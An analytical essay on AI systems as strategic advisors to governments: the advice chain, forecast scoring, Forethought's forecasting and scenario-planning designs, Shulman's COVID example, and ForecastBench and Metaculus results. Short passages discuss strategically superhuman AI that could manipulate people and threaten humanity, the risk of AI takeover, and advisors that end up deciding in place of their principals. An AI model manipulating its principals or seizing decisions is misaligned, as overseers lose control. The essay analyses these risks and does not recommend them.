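# Superhuman AI strategic advisors for states

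## What a superhuman strategic advisor is

A superhuman strategic advisor is an AI system that reliably gives better strategic advice than the best human staff. Strategic advice is advice on what a state should do when others will react and the outcome is uncertain, for example whether to call up reserves, what to offer in a negotiation, or how to answer a tariff. A flood forecast is not strategic advice, because the rain does not depend on how the town responds.

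Nobody has publicly demonstrated a superhuman strategic advisor. Governments today can use large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Most people use language models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. An advisor built in the next few years would probably have a frontier model at its centre, connected to reports, databases and search tools.

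Rulers had difficulty taking advice long before AI. Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513, states as a general rule that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised, because he cannot reconcile counsellors who disagree or see which of them are serving their own interests. Machiavelli allowed one exception, a prince who happens to hand everything over to a single very prudent man, but he thought this would not last because that man would soon take the state from the prince. A ruler needs some judgment to recognise good advice, and a better counsellor does not remove that need. It might make the problem worse, since the ruler is even less able to follow the counsellor's reasoning.

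### Whom the advisor serves, and what counts as better

The principal is the person or body the advisor is there to serve. Economists use the word in the "principal-agent problem": the person who does the work often knows more than the person who ordered it, and may want something different. (This account speaks of an advisor and a principal because in AI an "agent" usually means a system that takes actions by itself.)

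When an advisor works for a state, it is not obvious whether its principal is the head of government, the cabinet, or the public in whose name they act. If a president is up for re-election while a rival masses troops on the border, a tense standoff might help the campaign and a quiet concession might serve the country. An advisor loyal to the president and one loyal to the state could then both give excellent but opposite advice.

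So "better" has to mean better at reaching the principal's goals, whoever the principal is, and better over many cases, because anyone can predict one invasion correctly by luck. The comparison should be with the best staff a government could assemble, working with the same information and the same deadline. A model does not meet this standard if it only beats one exhausted desk officer, or if it wins only because it had intercepted messages that the staff never saw.

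It is less clear whether the human staff in the comparison may also use AI. If they may, the standard rises as AI improves, and a model could become very powerful without ever meeting it. For a government, the sensible comparison is probably with the staff it would otherwise have, many of whom already use chatbots.

An advisor only makes recommendations. A system that decides makes choices that take effect unless somebody intervenes, and a system that acts sends the orders or writes to the other side by itself. The same software can fill any of these roles, depending on what the people around it do. If a general has ninety seconds to approve each recommendation, or has approved the last four hundred without a change, then in practice the model decides, even if its official role is to advise.

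### The advice chain

Suppose a rival has moved 60,000 soldiers to a shared border and calls it an exercise. The government asks an AI advisor whether to call up its reserves, publish what it has seen and propose talks, or wait. The advice chain is the path from the information the model receives, through its predictions and values, to its recommendation, the leader's decision and the execution of that decision.

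The chain starts with the information feed, meaning the reports, data, documents and searches the advisor bases its advice on. Here that would be satellite images, intercepted calls, embassy cables and the rival's own newspapers. Some of it will be wrong, and the rival may have staged some of it, for example by pitching empty tents or having an officer lie on a telephone he expects to be tapped.

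From the feed the model produces predictions. The useful ones are conditional, because the rival will respond to whatever the government does. Say the model puts the chance of an attack within a month at 20% if the government waits and at 12% if it calls up the reserves. (These numbers, like all the numbers in the example, are invented.)

Predictions alone do not recommend anything. Somebody has to put a weight on the outcomes, and this is where values enter. Let an attack count as a loss of 100, and let calling up the reserves cost *c* on the same scale, for the money, the disrupted economy and the alarm among allies. Then the expected losses are

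$$\text{wait: } 0.20 \times 100 = 20 \qquad\qquad \text{call up: } 0.12 \times 100 + c = 12 + c$$

Calling up the reserves is better than waiting if *c* is below 8 and worse if *c* is above 8. Someone who sets *c* at 5 gets a total of 17 and should mobilise, while someone who sets it at 10 gets 22 and should wait, even though both have the same reports and predictions. (The sum leaves out the option of talks and assumes that an attack would do equal damage in both cases, which favours waiting.) If the advisor's whole answer is "call up the reserves", that answer depends on a value of *c* that the leader has not seen. The recommendation then contains a hidden value judgment, which is an unstated choice about what matters and how much.

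The advisor then makes a recommendation, either bare or with a legible explanation. A bare recommendation tells the leader what to do without giving reasons that the leader can examine. A legible explanation gives reasons that a less capable reader can check, such as which reports carried the most weight, why the field hospitals matter more than the tents, and what new fact would reverse the advice.

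The leader then decides whether to follow the advice, reject it, or ask a general who has commanded troops on that border. Acting on the advisor's recommendation in place of her own judgment is deference, and philosophers have argued at length about when it is rational to defer to a better judge.

The last link is execution. Ministries have to find the reservists, and the trains have to run. The rival sees this and responds, its response goes into the information feed, and the chain starts again. Poor execution can also make sound advice look much like bad advice to outsiders, as when the call-up is slow and chaotic and the rival attacks anyway.

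Improving one step in the advisory process has a limited effect on the whole. For example, a model with excellent judgment will still reach the wrong conclusion if it relies on staged photographs.

### Scoring the predictions

Prediction is the easiest link to measure. One property to look for is calibration, which means, for example, that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A tester can check this by collecting all of a system's forecasts of about 70% and counting how many came true.

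The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. For *N* forecasts, with *p* the probability given and *o* the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not),

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose the government waited, and the advisor had made three forecasts for the month.

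| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50,000 troops are still at the border | 80% | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| The rival attacks | 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |
| The rival agrees to talks | 60% | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.44, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.15. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A forecaster who had leaned the same way on each question but with total confidence (100%, 0%, 100%) would have been right twice and wrong once and scored 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Squaring the gaps penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which is roughly what one wants when judging an advisor on war.

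Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose there are a hundred troop build-ups, and ten end in an attack. A forecaster who gives every build-up a 10% chance of attack is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but doesn't help a government tell which ones are dangerous. A second forecaster gives twenty of them a 40% chance, and eight of those end in an attack. The other eighty get a 2.5% chance, and two of those do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and scores only slightly better, at about 0.07, but has shown the government which build-ups to worry about.

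A more serious limit is that forecasts can be checked only for the option the government chose. The government waited, so nobody will ever find out whether 12% was the right figure for calling up the reserves, even though the advice rested on the difference between 20% and 12%. Similarly, if a government heeds a warning, the attack may not come, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. A good Brier score is therefore evidence about only one part of strategic advice.

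### Where the idea comes from

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the consequences of advanced AI, gave the best-known statement of the hope that AI could advise governments better than people do, in a 2024 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He described advisors that leaders could trust and that would be better than any human at, for instance, working out other states' intentions or the political results of a legal manoeuvre. Shulman argued that such questions, usually treated as matters of subjective judgment, seem to have factual answers, because some people already do better on them than others. He also noted that an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and gets a proposal that suits OpenAI very well, has reason to doubt it.

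Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, has argued for similar systems, which he calls "AI intellectuals". They would provide high-level analysis and judgment, and their authority would come from a record that people can check. He expects them to arrive gradually and to be mediocre at first.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presents the same idea as a danger. It proposes the term "strategically superhuman" for AI agents that can outdo even the best human teams at acting strategically in the real world. The author divides this ability into predicting the world, and above all people; social skills, including persuasion, manipulation and coalition building; and planning and gathering resources over years. The author expects AI to threaten humanity's survival no earlier than agents match humans at this, and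 probably soon after. The projects the author fears most include "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots".

That definition is about action, whereas an advisor only makes recommendations. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with no money would hardly threaten anyone, the author answered that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman, because it would lack the resources to rival the most capable human groups. An advisor has no army or treasury of its own, but the state it advises does. A state that carries out every recommendation without reflection therefore comes close to being the agent the post warns about.

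The skills on this list also make it difficult to build an advisor that cannot manipulate people, although manipulation is not part of the job. An advisor has to predict how a foreign leader will take an offer, which is close to knowing what would persuade him, and there is no obvious reason why that skill would work only on foreign leaders.

### Leaders already ask chatbots

Political leaders already consult AI systems that fall short of a superhuman advisor. Cortellessa (2026) reports in *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile of Donald Trump, that Trump spent hours questioning Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and very unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably be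 glad to see him fall. The next month Trump ordered the operation to capture Maduro, and crowds celebrated. Officials said that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Goddard (2026) reproduces the passage in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*.

According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The article reports that Grok made a prediction, but not that it compared options or recommended one. The prediction was also a weak test of Grok's forecasting, because it came without a probability and "many people will celebrate" is hard to get wrong about an unpopular ruler. One correct prediction of that kind is almost no evidence of how the same model would do on a question where well-informed people disagree, such as whether the army would fight.

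On 28 October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the report. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they argued that prompts and answers from official business are presidential records that the law requires him to keep, and asked whether outside companies can see or retain them.

Elsewhere, the known uses are more modest. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes several. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The seven prompts included a request for podcasts to appear on and a question about why small firms were slow to adopt AI. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing,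 down to the wording.

AlgorithmWatch is concerned that AI may influence ministers without their noticing, though it does not claim that they hand over their decisions wholesale. Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether ministers use AI at all. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

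## What has been proposed, and how it would work

In February 2026, Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how to prepare for rapid AI progress, published *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of designs for tools that current or near-future AI could support. Forethought worries that people are building advanced AI with little idea of where it leads. The series is meant to help them avoid unforced errors, meaning mistakes they would not make if they understood their situation. The designs closest to strategic advice are in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, which describes an automated forecaster, a scenario planner and an automated analyst of public information.

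These tools cover the early steps of the advice chain, from the information feed to the predictions. They do not recommend anything, so a government that had all of them would still have to decide how bad a call-up of reserves is compared with an attack. Forethought wants the tools to reach as many people as possible, but it expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first because the tools may take time to learn and a lot of computing power to run.

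### Automated forecasting

The forecaster would answer any question about the future roughly as well as a superforecaster, and roughly as easily as a search engine. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly finished near the top in forecasting tournaments. The government in the border example could ask the forecaster whether its rival will attack.

The software first turns the question into more specific ones that will have definite answers. "Will the rival attack?" might become "Will at least 1,000 of the rival's soldiers cross the border by 30 November?" and "Will the rival fire missiles at our territory by 30 November?" Forecasters call this operationalizing a question. It is easy to get wrong. For example, most ministers would call a naval blockade an attack, but neither of these questions covers one. Forethought therefore suggests that the software generate many versions and pick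 a few, perhaps with the user's help.

For each version, a model with extra training in forecasting looks for a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such things happen. If 10 of 100 earlier troop build-ups ended in an attack, the starting estimate is 10%. The model then searches for whatever sets this case apart, possibly in the user's own confidential data. Suppose the rival has put up field hospitals, and the records show field hospitals in 6 of the 10 build-ups that ended in an attack and in 18 of the 90 that did not. Of the 24 build-ups with hospitals, 6 led to an attack, so the estimate rises to 25%. A report that the rival's officers are still going on leave might bring it down to 20%. (Records this tidy rarely exist, so in practice the model would do much of this by judgment.)

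The software then explains the answer, including how it may differ from what the user had in mind. It could also warn the user that its record on such questions is poor, or suggest early signs to watch for.

Forethought thinks a basic version is already within reach and that current systems are about as good as strong human forecasters. It sees the main bottleneck as the accuracy and calibration of the predictions and the quality of the explanations. Language models are well calibrated on some questions and badly on others, and they often fail to detect that a question is unlike anything in their training. This is a serious weakness in an advisor, because past cases help least with some of the most important questions. For example, there are no comparable cases for predicting what happens when the first state automates its AI research.

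Developers of forecasting systems have a big advantage because most questions eventually get an answer. They can train a model on the difference between its forecasts and what happened. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) describes how this might work. Some AI systems can write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others can forecast the answers, and others can read the paper the next day and mark the forecasts. That produces so much data that a model can pick up instincts nobody could put into words.

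For questions one to twelve months ahead, there are too few known answers to train on directly. Finnveden suggests telling different systems to reason in different ways, then training on the ways that produce better forecasts. Beyond a year there is hardly anything to train on, so people have to judge the reasoning themselves, using what they learned from the shorter questions. He wants those lessons in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy do badly here", because a 100,000-word prompt that nobody understands gives people little reason to trust it on ten-year questions, even if it works on six-month ones.

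Developers can also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next, which Finnveden calls past-casting. This is difficult because websites update old articles, so a page dated March may contain a fact from June. Halawi and colleagues, whose 2024 forecasting system Finnveden discusses, therefore allowed only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web.

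Even with perfect dating, there would be little data about the events that governments care about. Shulman pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a developer can generate millions of games of Go but has only one world economy to learn from. Big events are also related to one another. For example, a model corrected on its forecasts about quantum mechanics has learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so it can no longer forecast them without hindsight. He contrasted this with the romantic lives of 100 million people, which are largely independent of one another and would make an excellent training set. Wars are much more like the economy, so I expect models to become good at forecasting them later than at answering questions where past answers are plentiful.

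### Scenario planning

A government also wants to know the consequences of each option it has. Organisations explore this today through scenario planning, in which experts spend days in a workshop thinking through several possible futures. Forethought's second design would automate this slow and expensive process.

The user describes a situation and a proposed action, such as calling up the reserves. The software prompts the user for missing details, such as whether the ally knows in advance, and the user can fix each one or let it vary. It then identifies the main actors and forces and gathers background on them. Language models play the actors, as in a role-playing game, with one as the rival's president, another as his general staff and another as a nervous ally. At each step they choose what to do, and another model, the "game master", decides the results, such as whether the call-up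 is orderly and how far the currency falls.

The software simulates the scenario hundreds of times, looks for patterns, and reports how often each outcome occurred and where the runs diverged. The user can then ask what would change if she proposed talks on the first day. Forethought also wants the tool to flag unlikely disasters and points where a small change could change the outcome.

The main obstacle for this tool is validation and trust, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can run it on historical crises, test whether it contradicts itself, and compare it with expert judgment, but these checks don't settle whether its runs capture real dynamics or are just coherent stories. Forethought worries most about the game master, because a systematic bias there would distort everything that follows.

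More runs do not help with that. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 35%, but the game master lets the rival back down too easily, so that only 20% of runs end in an attack. The sampling error after *n* runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} = 0.02$$

for 400 runs. The tool reports 20%, give or take two points, and 40,000 runs would only make the wrong number more precise. A bias that affected every option equally would matter less, since the options would probably still come out in the right order. But a game master that misjudges how a rival takes a mobilisation spoils the comparison between mobilising and waiting, which is what the government asked about.

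As remedies, Forethought proposes running the tool on situations whose outcome is known, comparing its near-term results with expert forecasts, and using better forecasting systems to inform the game master. It admits that how to improve the tool is less clear than how to improve forecasting. It also argues that an unvalidated tool could still be useful, because scenario planning has always served more to broaden people's thinking than to predict.

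A reader with experience of scenario planning, commenting under Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, objected that much of its value comes from putting the right people in a room and making them think about the future, and that leaders who receive a finished report instead may lose the skill of imagining futures for themselves. I think this is right about fully automated scenario planning. A cabinet that played itself in an exercise, with software playing the rival and running the game, would probably keep most of the benefit.

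### Analysis of open sources

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis based on public information, such as company filings, commercial satellite photographs, and politicians' past statements. Skilled analysts and investigative journalists do it well but slowly. Forethought has proposed a tool that would let a reader click on any reported action or statement and get a short account of the likely motives behind it.

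The software would keep a database of established facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. When a news story arrived, a model would use the database to draw new inferences from it, and a summarizer would pass on the few that matter. If the rival's defence minister announced that the border exercise would end on Friday, the tool might offer three explanations with the evidence for each: the exercise really is ending, he wants the neighbour to relax, or he is reassuring his own public. Forethought would start with one field, such as geopolitics, and recruit experts to advise on how good analysts work.

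Forethought identifies two bottlenecks, access to information and accuracy. Much of the relevant information is private, often where analysis would be most valuable, and people have more reason to publish selectively once they know that software reads everything they publish. Plausible theories about a minister's motives are easy to generate, but it is hard, and sometimes impossible, to find out from public sources which is true. A confident summary could do harm if many people relied on it. Forethought's best guess is that public information leaves enough room for improvement to make the tool worthwhile, but it is not confident.

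The private-information problem is smaller for a government with its own spies, since it can add its secrets to the database. But the same tool would let journalists and rival states do some of what only intelligence agencies can do now, which is much of the reason Forethought proposes it.

### An advisor in the COVID-19 pandemic

Unlike these tools, the advisor in Shulman's main example in the 80,000 Hours interview also tells people what to do. He went through the COVID-19 pandemic roughly in order and claimed that better advice would have helped at nearly every stage.

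Shulman began with the period before the outbreak. Experts already knew that a pandemic was likely at some point and that coronaviruses were a leading candidate, since two earlier ones, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks that health authorities contained. Shulman put the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thought that up to $100 billion a year would have been worth spending on prevention, such as sensors that detect new pathogens. At that level of damage, spending $100 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point. This calculation is simple, and Shulman did not explain what an advisor would have added, though presumably a forecast that everyone trusted would have been harder to ignore.

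When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. Shulman imagined AI advisors at both ends of the hierarchy. One in Beijing would read the newspapers and the confused local reports, estimate the chance that the outbreak would get out of control, and forecast the damage to the economy and the party's reputation. Another in Wuhan would tell the local official what the country as a whole needed from him. If he raised a false alarm, he could say that he had followed the honest advisor.

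While containment was still possible, the advisor would have urged officials to stop flights and to trace contacts by finding and testing the people each patient had met. It would also have told them whether their tracing was good enough to stop the spread and, if not, what to change.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a test that was faulty and late, and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman's advisor would have explained to the president how the resulting spread could hurt his chances of re-election, and told him that overriding the CDC would help.

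Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme, paid for mass production of Covid vaccines before the trials were finished. Shulman thought the government should have spent at least ten times as much, and that European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He also thought the US should have run challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner. An AI advisor would have predicted the quibbles about which version of the virus to use and the committees that went home for the weekend, and told the president whom to replace and which rule to cancel. Shulman said Trump wanted a vaccine quickly but could not be everywhere or hire enough experts he trusted, and AI would have supplied them.

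After the vaccines arrived, Shulman's advisor would have tried to persuade the public to take them. He imagined an AI system that conservatives trusted, perhaps Grok, telling them that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters in particular.

In several of these stages, the advisor mainly gives people political cover. Shulman argues that officials fear clear blame more than they want good results, and public advice that everyone trusts changes who gets blamed.

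| What the official does | Nobody has a trusted forecast | A trusted public forecast favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, and the danger fades | Critics blame him for waste or panic | He can point to the forecast |
| Waits, and the danger grows | He can claim that nobody knew | Critics blame him for ignoring the forecast |

Advice from an AI can protect officials from blame only if the people who would blame them know about the advice and trust it. Advice given privately to a president can protect her staff but not her, because the people who would blame her don't know about it. The same protection would extend to officials who follow bad advice, and they may then stop asking whether the advice is bad.

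Shulman told the story with hindsight, so it shows what an ideal advisor could have done, not what a real one would have known in January 2020. At most of these stages, somebody already had the right answer. Shulman said the people who understood the field best were the ones who believed vaccines could come quickly. So I read the example as an argument for credible advice that reaches the right official in time, more than for advice of superhuman quality.

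Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, also raised the problem of sabotage. Fast vaccines happened to serve Trump's interest in re-election, but his opponents could have asked their own advisors how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that much of the public would find this appalling, and that the tactic depends on voters blaming the wrong side. If voters had advisors that could tell them who was responsible, and even 5% of them switched sides as a result, sabotage would no longer help the opponents. This argument assumes that voters, as well as the president, get honest advice.

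### Advice before the main decisions on AI

Shulman and Finnveden both want this kind of advice for decisions about advanced AI itself, and Finnveden argues that it needs to arrive before those decisions are made. He reasons that almost nobody with power wants AI systems to seize control from humans, and almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct. If either happens, he thinks it will probably be because people who could have prevented it misjudged the risk. In his Forethought essay, he estimates that his probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

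That is one person's subjective estimate, and it assumes that dangerous choices would come mostly from mistaken beliefs. A leader might accept that her AI programme carries a one-in-ten risk of disaster and go ahead because she expects her rival to do the same. A better estimate of the risk would not stop her, but advice on a treaty she could rely on might. Finnveden hopes for that too, and suggests in the earlier essay, *Project ideas*, that AI could help design treaties and monitoring systems.

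Advice of this kind may not come early enough by itself. Finnveden separates AI's usefulness for understanding (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) from its usefulness for building (coding, AI research, biology, robots), and sees four typical differences. Builders get quicker and clearer feedback, since a program runs or crashes, while a policy may take ten years to fail. They can use precise mathematical models more often. Their problems are easier to divide into specialised parts, whereas a question about a foreign government mixes economics, history and personalities. Politics also distorts people's judgment less when they assess a bridge than when they assess a sanctions policy.

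Current methods of training AI depend heavily on good feedback, so AI's skill at building is likely to improve faster than its understanding. AI could then become able to create dangerous technologies before it can advise on how to handle them. Finnveden proposes deliberately speeding up progress in understanding, an approach known as differential development. He suspects this is good but is not confident. He would invest in benchmarks for forecasting, systems that write and mark their own forecasting questions, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth and which mislead them.

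Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, make a similar case for a wider range of tools, including automated negotiation and the verification of treaties. During rapid progress, they argue, even a gain of a few months could put a protective capability ahead of the danger it protects against. They describe four ways to gain that time:

- collect specialised data and build tests, for example a dataset of mistakes that decision-makers have made
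- add software around existing models to make them better at one task
- persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on these uses
- remove the obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a bad interface or a lack of trust

A group can do most of this work without anyone's permission, while slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30% of the people working to prevent existential catastrophes should already be focusing on such tools.

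In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber imagines every government listening to trusted AI advisors. He expects advisors that reason reliably, in ways that people and other advisors can recognise as reliable, to warn against a runaway acceleration of AI progress if and only if it is dangerous. Each government would know that its rivals were hearing the same advice. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisors to give this warning, because an advisor with a fixed answer would lose the trust that the plan depends on.

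### A non-partisan agency

Finnveden's most concrete proposal for governments is a non-partisan agency that uses the best AI available to advise on policy. He models it on the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s. Before that, Congress relied for budget figures on the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president appoints. An AI agency would similarly make the government less dependent on the AI companies' own advisors, and would keep it from getting all its AI advice from systems built under the sitting president.

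As evidence that such a non-partisan body can work, Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of the effects of both parties' proposals had been credible. In another version of the plan, the government would require any AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and the body would only check that it was.

He thinks the timing matters because nobody yet knows which side AI advice will favour on most controversies. Parties might agree now to give weight to a well-designed system, since each expects the evidence to support what it already believes. Once the system's advice contradicts one party's position on taxes or immigration, that party has a reason to call the system unreliable. Starting early also helps because trust takes years to build.

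The comparison with the CBO is weaker for war and crises. The CBO publishes its estimates, and economists of both parties have time to check them. Advice on a troop build-up is usually secret and urgent, and outsiders would see little of it. The CBO also clearly answers to Congress, while the founders of an AI agency would have to decide whether it answers to the legislature, the cabinet or both. For crises, I find the body that checks AI systems more plausible than the one that gives advice, because it could test a system thoroughly before a crisis begins.

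Finnveden tentatively guesses that developers should improve the tools elsewhere before working with governments, because that would involve a lot of friction.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to working on these tools is that ordinary AI progress will produce good advice anyway. Zershaaneh Qureshi lists this among the possible pitfalls in *AI for societal decision making*, an introduction to an article for 80,000 Hours. Shulman himself made much of the argument. He reasoned that an AI system that writes software has to predict whether the program will crash, so much of the skill of forecasting comes with general ability, and that financial traders would pay a great deal for the rest.

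Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that markets will produce most valuable applications soon after they become possible, and that nobody will bring one forward by decades. But they argue that some tools could come many months or even years earlier, particularly those with little commercial appeal. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* cautions that strong and lasting boosts are generally hard to achieve. Finnveden advises leaving alone whatever more computing power will solve or industry already wants.

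I think the objection is mostly right about raw forecasting skill, because nobody needs to subsidise a better model. But I think it is mostly wrong about the rest, because it is much less clear who would pay for the agency or for a public record of how well the models do on ten-year questions.

A second worry, which Forethought raises itself, is that the tools would help schemers as much as anyone else. Somebody planning to enrich himself or seize power at the public's expense could use a scenario planner to find the plan least likely to fail. If results keep improving with more computing power, those who can afford the best foresight could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain and keep power. Forethought proposes spreading the strategic-awareness tools widely, so that many people can see through a self-serving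 move. Finnveden would like companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

Wide distribution works well against schemers who act in public, but less well against those who hide, because the public version of the tool has access only to public information. It is also in tension with Forethought's expectation that governments and large organisations will be the main users for some time. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm overall, but calls this a judgement call that people should revisit.

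The advice could also come too late. Goldhaber worries that a trustworthy advisor takes longer to build than a clever one. Forethought notes that some tools may need to be very good before anyone wants them, and that somebody inside each organisation has to stake their reputation on adopting them. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that argues against leaving everything to later, better AI. They worry that decisions that are hard to reverse would come in quick succession.

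The proposed remedy is to build the components and the track record now, before the models are good enough, and to swap in better models as they appear. This seems sensible for forecasting, where a system can start building a record immediately. But no system can build a track record of advice on situations that have never occurred, such as an uncontrolled acceleration in AI.

Asking advanced AI whether advanced AI is dangerous is also somewhat circular. Finnveden replies that people might have good reason to trust one generation of systems while worrying about the next, more capable one, or might trust a system on questions where they can spot-check its answers. Either would be enough for his plan, provided the trustworthy generation lasts long enough for governments to use its advice.

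## What current systems can do in forecasting and simulated crises

By the end of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. Their ability to handle a crisis is much less clear. Most of the evidence on crises comes from games in which language models play national leaders, and the rules of those games explain part of the models' behavior.

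### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. It has two types of question. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and figures from the conflict database ACLED. The market questions come from four platforms where people bet on events or publish probabilities for them. The institute thinks market questions are the better test of human-like skill, because they often need judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up a lot of numbers, which suits language models.

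The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

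"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so a real gap is more plausible.

ForecastBench now ranks forecasters on a Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a percentage. Someone who always answers 50% gets 50%, and a perfect forecaster gets 100%. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions when the index was introduced in March 2026. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

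Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, but *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July post, makes several good points. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them, which it admits gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

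The comparison also favoured the humans in one way. A reader of an earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of many people, which is usually more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit by combining several models.

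Good Judgment's most serious complaint is about copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and one older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters in the benchmark on 11 August had done worse than the price, and that none had beaten it by more than luck could explain after allowing for so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. They may be level on market questions partly because both stay close to the public market price. Governments often need forecasts on questions that have no market, and these results give little evidence about who would do better on those.

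Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts for the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market, but it cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, but this gave the superforecasters only a small advantage on the Brier score, where lower is better. If the market was at 92%, it scored 0.08², or 0.0064, against 0 for the superforecasters. If the bank had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible.

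### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs FutureEval tournaments in which developers' bots forecast the same questions as a team of ten paid Pro Forecasters. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the bots cannot have read the answers. Several earlier papers claimed that AI had beaten superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, casts doubt on those claims because information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

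The table gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the Pros. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The scores are in Metaculus's own points, not Brier scores.

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
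| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. Nearly all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, and a tie in summer 2026 is at least consistent with that.

Four of the ten professional forecasters beat every bot in the summer tournament. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a government that bought a forecasting bot without checking its record would probably get one that forecasts much worse than the professionals.

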